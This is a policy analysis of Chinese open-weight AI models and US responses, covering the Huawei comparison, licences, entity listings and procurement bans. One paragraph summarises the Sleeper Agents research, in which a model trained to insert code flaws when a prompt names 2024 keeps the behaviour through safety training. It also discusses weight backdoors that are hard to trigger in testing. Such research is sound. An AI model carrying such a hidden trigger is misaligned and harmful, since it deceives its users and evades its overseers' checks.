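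Analysts at Washington research groups have begun to worry that the United States has concentrated too much on frontier models. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that this strategy could be losing ground to cheaper open alternatives. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises what it calls "AI stack myopia", a fixation on the factors behind today's American lead that ignores how China will use its own strengths. It also doubts that other governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology.

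In Rhodium's December compute projections, fast growth in Chinese chip production could cancel out the benefit of strict American controls. That possibility is a reason to take state direction seriously, even though it has produced modest results in chips so far.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has long given a mixed assessment. In the 2019 CNAS report *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Gregory Allen found that Chinese leaders considered AI essential to economic and military power but saw themselves as weak in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. Talent is a much smaller problem for China now, but the weaknesses in chips and the software that runs on them remain after seven more years of plans and subsidies.

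Many American accounts still begin with China's plans. Lin observes that the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 appears in practically every briefing to Congress. A target sounds like a cause and is easier to cite and summarize than competition among dozens of Chinese companies.

### Are Chinese models like Huawei's network equipment?

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee fear that Chinese models will spread as equipment from Huawei and ZTE did, and cost even more to remove. Their chairmen wrote in November 2026 that the United States had "seen this movie before". The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it.

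Like the rural carriers, some US companies using AI chose Chinese products that were cheap and good enough. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, used Chinese models for customer support, programming and taking inventory. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the testing company Artificial Analysis gave them the same overall score.

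Luong cites Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Casado has explained that he meant 80% of the start-ups that use open models. He estimated that 20% to 30% of all start-ups use open models, so the share building on Chinese models would be 16% to 24%, which is still substantial.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker on how much control the supplier keeps, which depends on whether a company downloads a model or uses it on the developer's servers.

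| | Huawei network equipment | Downloaded Chinese model | Model on a Chinese company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data | The carrier, and possibly Huawei during maintenance | The company that runs the model | The Chinese company |
| Who can change it later | Huawei, through updates | The company that runs the model | The Chinese company |
| What removal takes | New hardware at every site | Finding the model, replacing it and testing again | A new supplier and new tests |

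The Huawei comparison is much stronger for DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to DeepSeek, than for downloaded copies of Qwen. A carrier relies on Huawei for repairs and software updates for years, while a company that downloads Qwen can run it on American machines without ever contacting Alibaba. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Chinese intelligence agencies could order Alibaba to cooperate, but Alibaba cannot read what Airbnb's customers type into a copy it has no access to.

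A developer could still hide something in the weights before publishing them. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that this is technically possible by training a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The House committees are right to warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, but nobody has publicly identified a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese model.

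In an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, technology companies defended open models, arguing that open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour and fix its weaknesses. The signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Their argument is also stronger for accidental flaws than for sabotage, because a researcher can run a model millions of times without finding the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. Even so, researchers can study Qwen far more freely than they could study Huawei's equipment inside a carrier's network.

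The committees acknowledge that a model is unlike a radio on a cell tower, and conclude that this makes the problem worse because adapted and renamed copies are hard to trace. That is a good reason to keep records, but replacing a model is still less expensive than replacing Huawei equipment was, since no one has to swap out hardware on towers. A support chatbot may need only a few weeks of tests, whereas Anysphere would have to repeat costly training to replace the Kimi model on which it built one of its own.

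Dependence could also grow through new versions. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and add that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. The quotation shows that people close to the state see dependence as useful, but it is not an instruction to Alibaba or Moonshot. The licences also have an ordinary commercial explanation, since the developers are losing money. The American company Meta likewise required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence for its Llama models.

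CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* considers what would happen to countries' control over their own AI if developers stopped publishing their best models. Companies would keep the copies they had downloaded, but those copies would fall further behind newer models each month. Huawei's customers faced a more severe version of this problem, because equipment eventually stops working without spare parts.

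The most serious danger in the House report has no equivalent in telecoms. Within a few days in September and October 2026, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial companies. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Criminals can download such a model whatever American companies use, so removing it from Airbnb would not have protected the banks. Better defences would have helped, and the committees recommend sharing threat information.

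The House investigations of 2012 and 2026 also both produced reports with classified annexes. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee based its public case largely on the companies' failure to answer its questions and put further evidence in the annex. Officials may know more than they can publish, but companies deciding whether to use Qwen have to rely on the public part of the 2026 report. It has stronger evidence on how Chinese models spread than on any harm a Chinese developer has deliberately caused through one.

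### Restrictions on Chinese AI companies

Washington began restricting particular companies over their role in surveillance, and the Commerce Department added the computer-vision company Megvii to the Entity List for this reason in October 2019. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, accusing the company of helping to modernise the Chinese military. A listing makes it hard for a company to buy American chips and software, but it does not stop Americans from downloading the company's models. Zhipu has since released some of the world's best open-weight models despite the listing.

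The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which now includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, restricts what the Pentagon can buy. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has generally been barred from contracting with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it will also be barred from buying most products and services that include theirs. American contractors therefore have a reason to check before then whether their software includes Alibaba's Qwen models.

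In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Texas, New York and Virginia had already banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. An agency can follow such an order fairly easily if it has American alternatives, and the risk of using Chinese AI is higher where officials handle tax or health records. The House committees' joint report cannot have prompted the order, because it came out a month later. A joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber security agency issued in September may have influenced the order, and the committees drew on it too.

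Private companies remain free to use Chinese models, and officials seem reluctant to change that. Reuters reported in November, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, to discourage it without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The USCC would go further, with independent security assessments and time-limited permission for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data.

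A disclosure rule would help only if it required companies to disclose how they use the model. Customers have good reason to care whether a chatbot sends their conversations to China, but much less reason to care whether an American company runs a modified Qwen on its own machines. Using the same label for both would penalize low-risk uses along with high-risk ones, and might lead companies to hide where their models came from.

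The other response is to compete. The House committees found that the United States had no open-weight model that matched Chinese ones on price and performance, and their first recommendation was to build one. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress had already begun work on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Nvidia released the open model Nemotron 3 in March, but Meta, once the leading American developer of open models, has been moving towards closed ones. If Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models mainly because of cost, a good American alternative would probably change more companies' decisions than warnings about Chinese models would.

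### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials say that the country's AI companies succeed through research and that Washington stretches the idea of national security too far. When South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek in February 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. This does not answer the American concern, because Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, so a company that handed over data on request would be acting legally in China.

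The claim about research is partly right. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published methods that developers elsewhere adopted, and neither needed state shareholders to produce its first strong models. But the claim is incomplete because Chinese developers also trained on American chips and, if Anthropic's records are accurate, some of them copied American models' answers on a large scale.

The complaint that the US stretches the idea of national security has some basis, since the Pentagon can label almost any large Chinese company a military one. The complaint is less convincing about Zhipu, given the reported visits by a military cyber unit. Beijing has also stretched the idea, by citing national security when it undid Meta's purchase of Manus.

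Distrust has also made good assessments harder to write. A USCC delegation went to China in July 2026 for the first time in seven years, and Kuiken complained afterwards that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, a China technology analyst quoted by Guancha, said Beijing sees the Commission as "a policy participant", not a neutral fact-finder. Chinese technology executives had little to gain from speaking frankly to people who might recommend restrictions on their companies. American officials therefore rely heavily on plans, company filings and procurement notices, which show what the Chinese state wants much better than how its AI companies respond.
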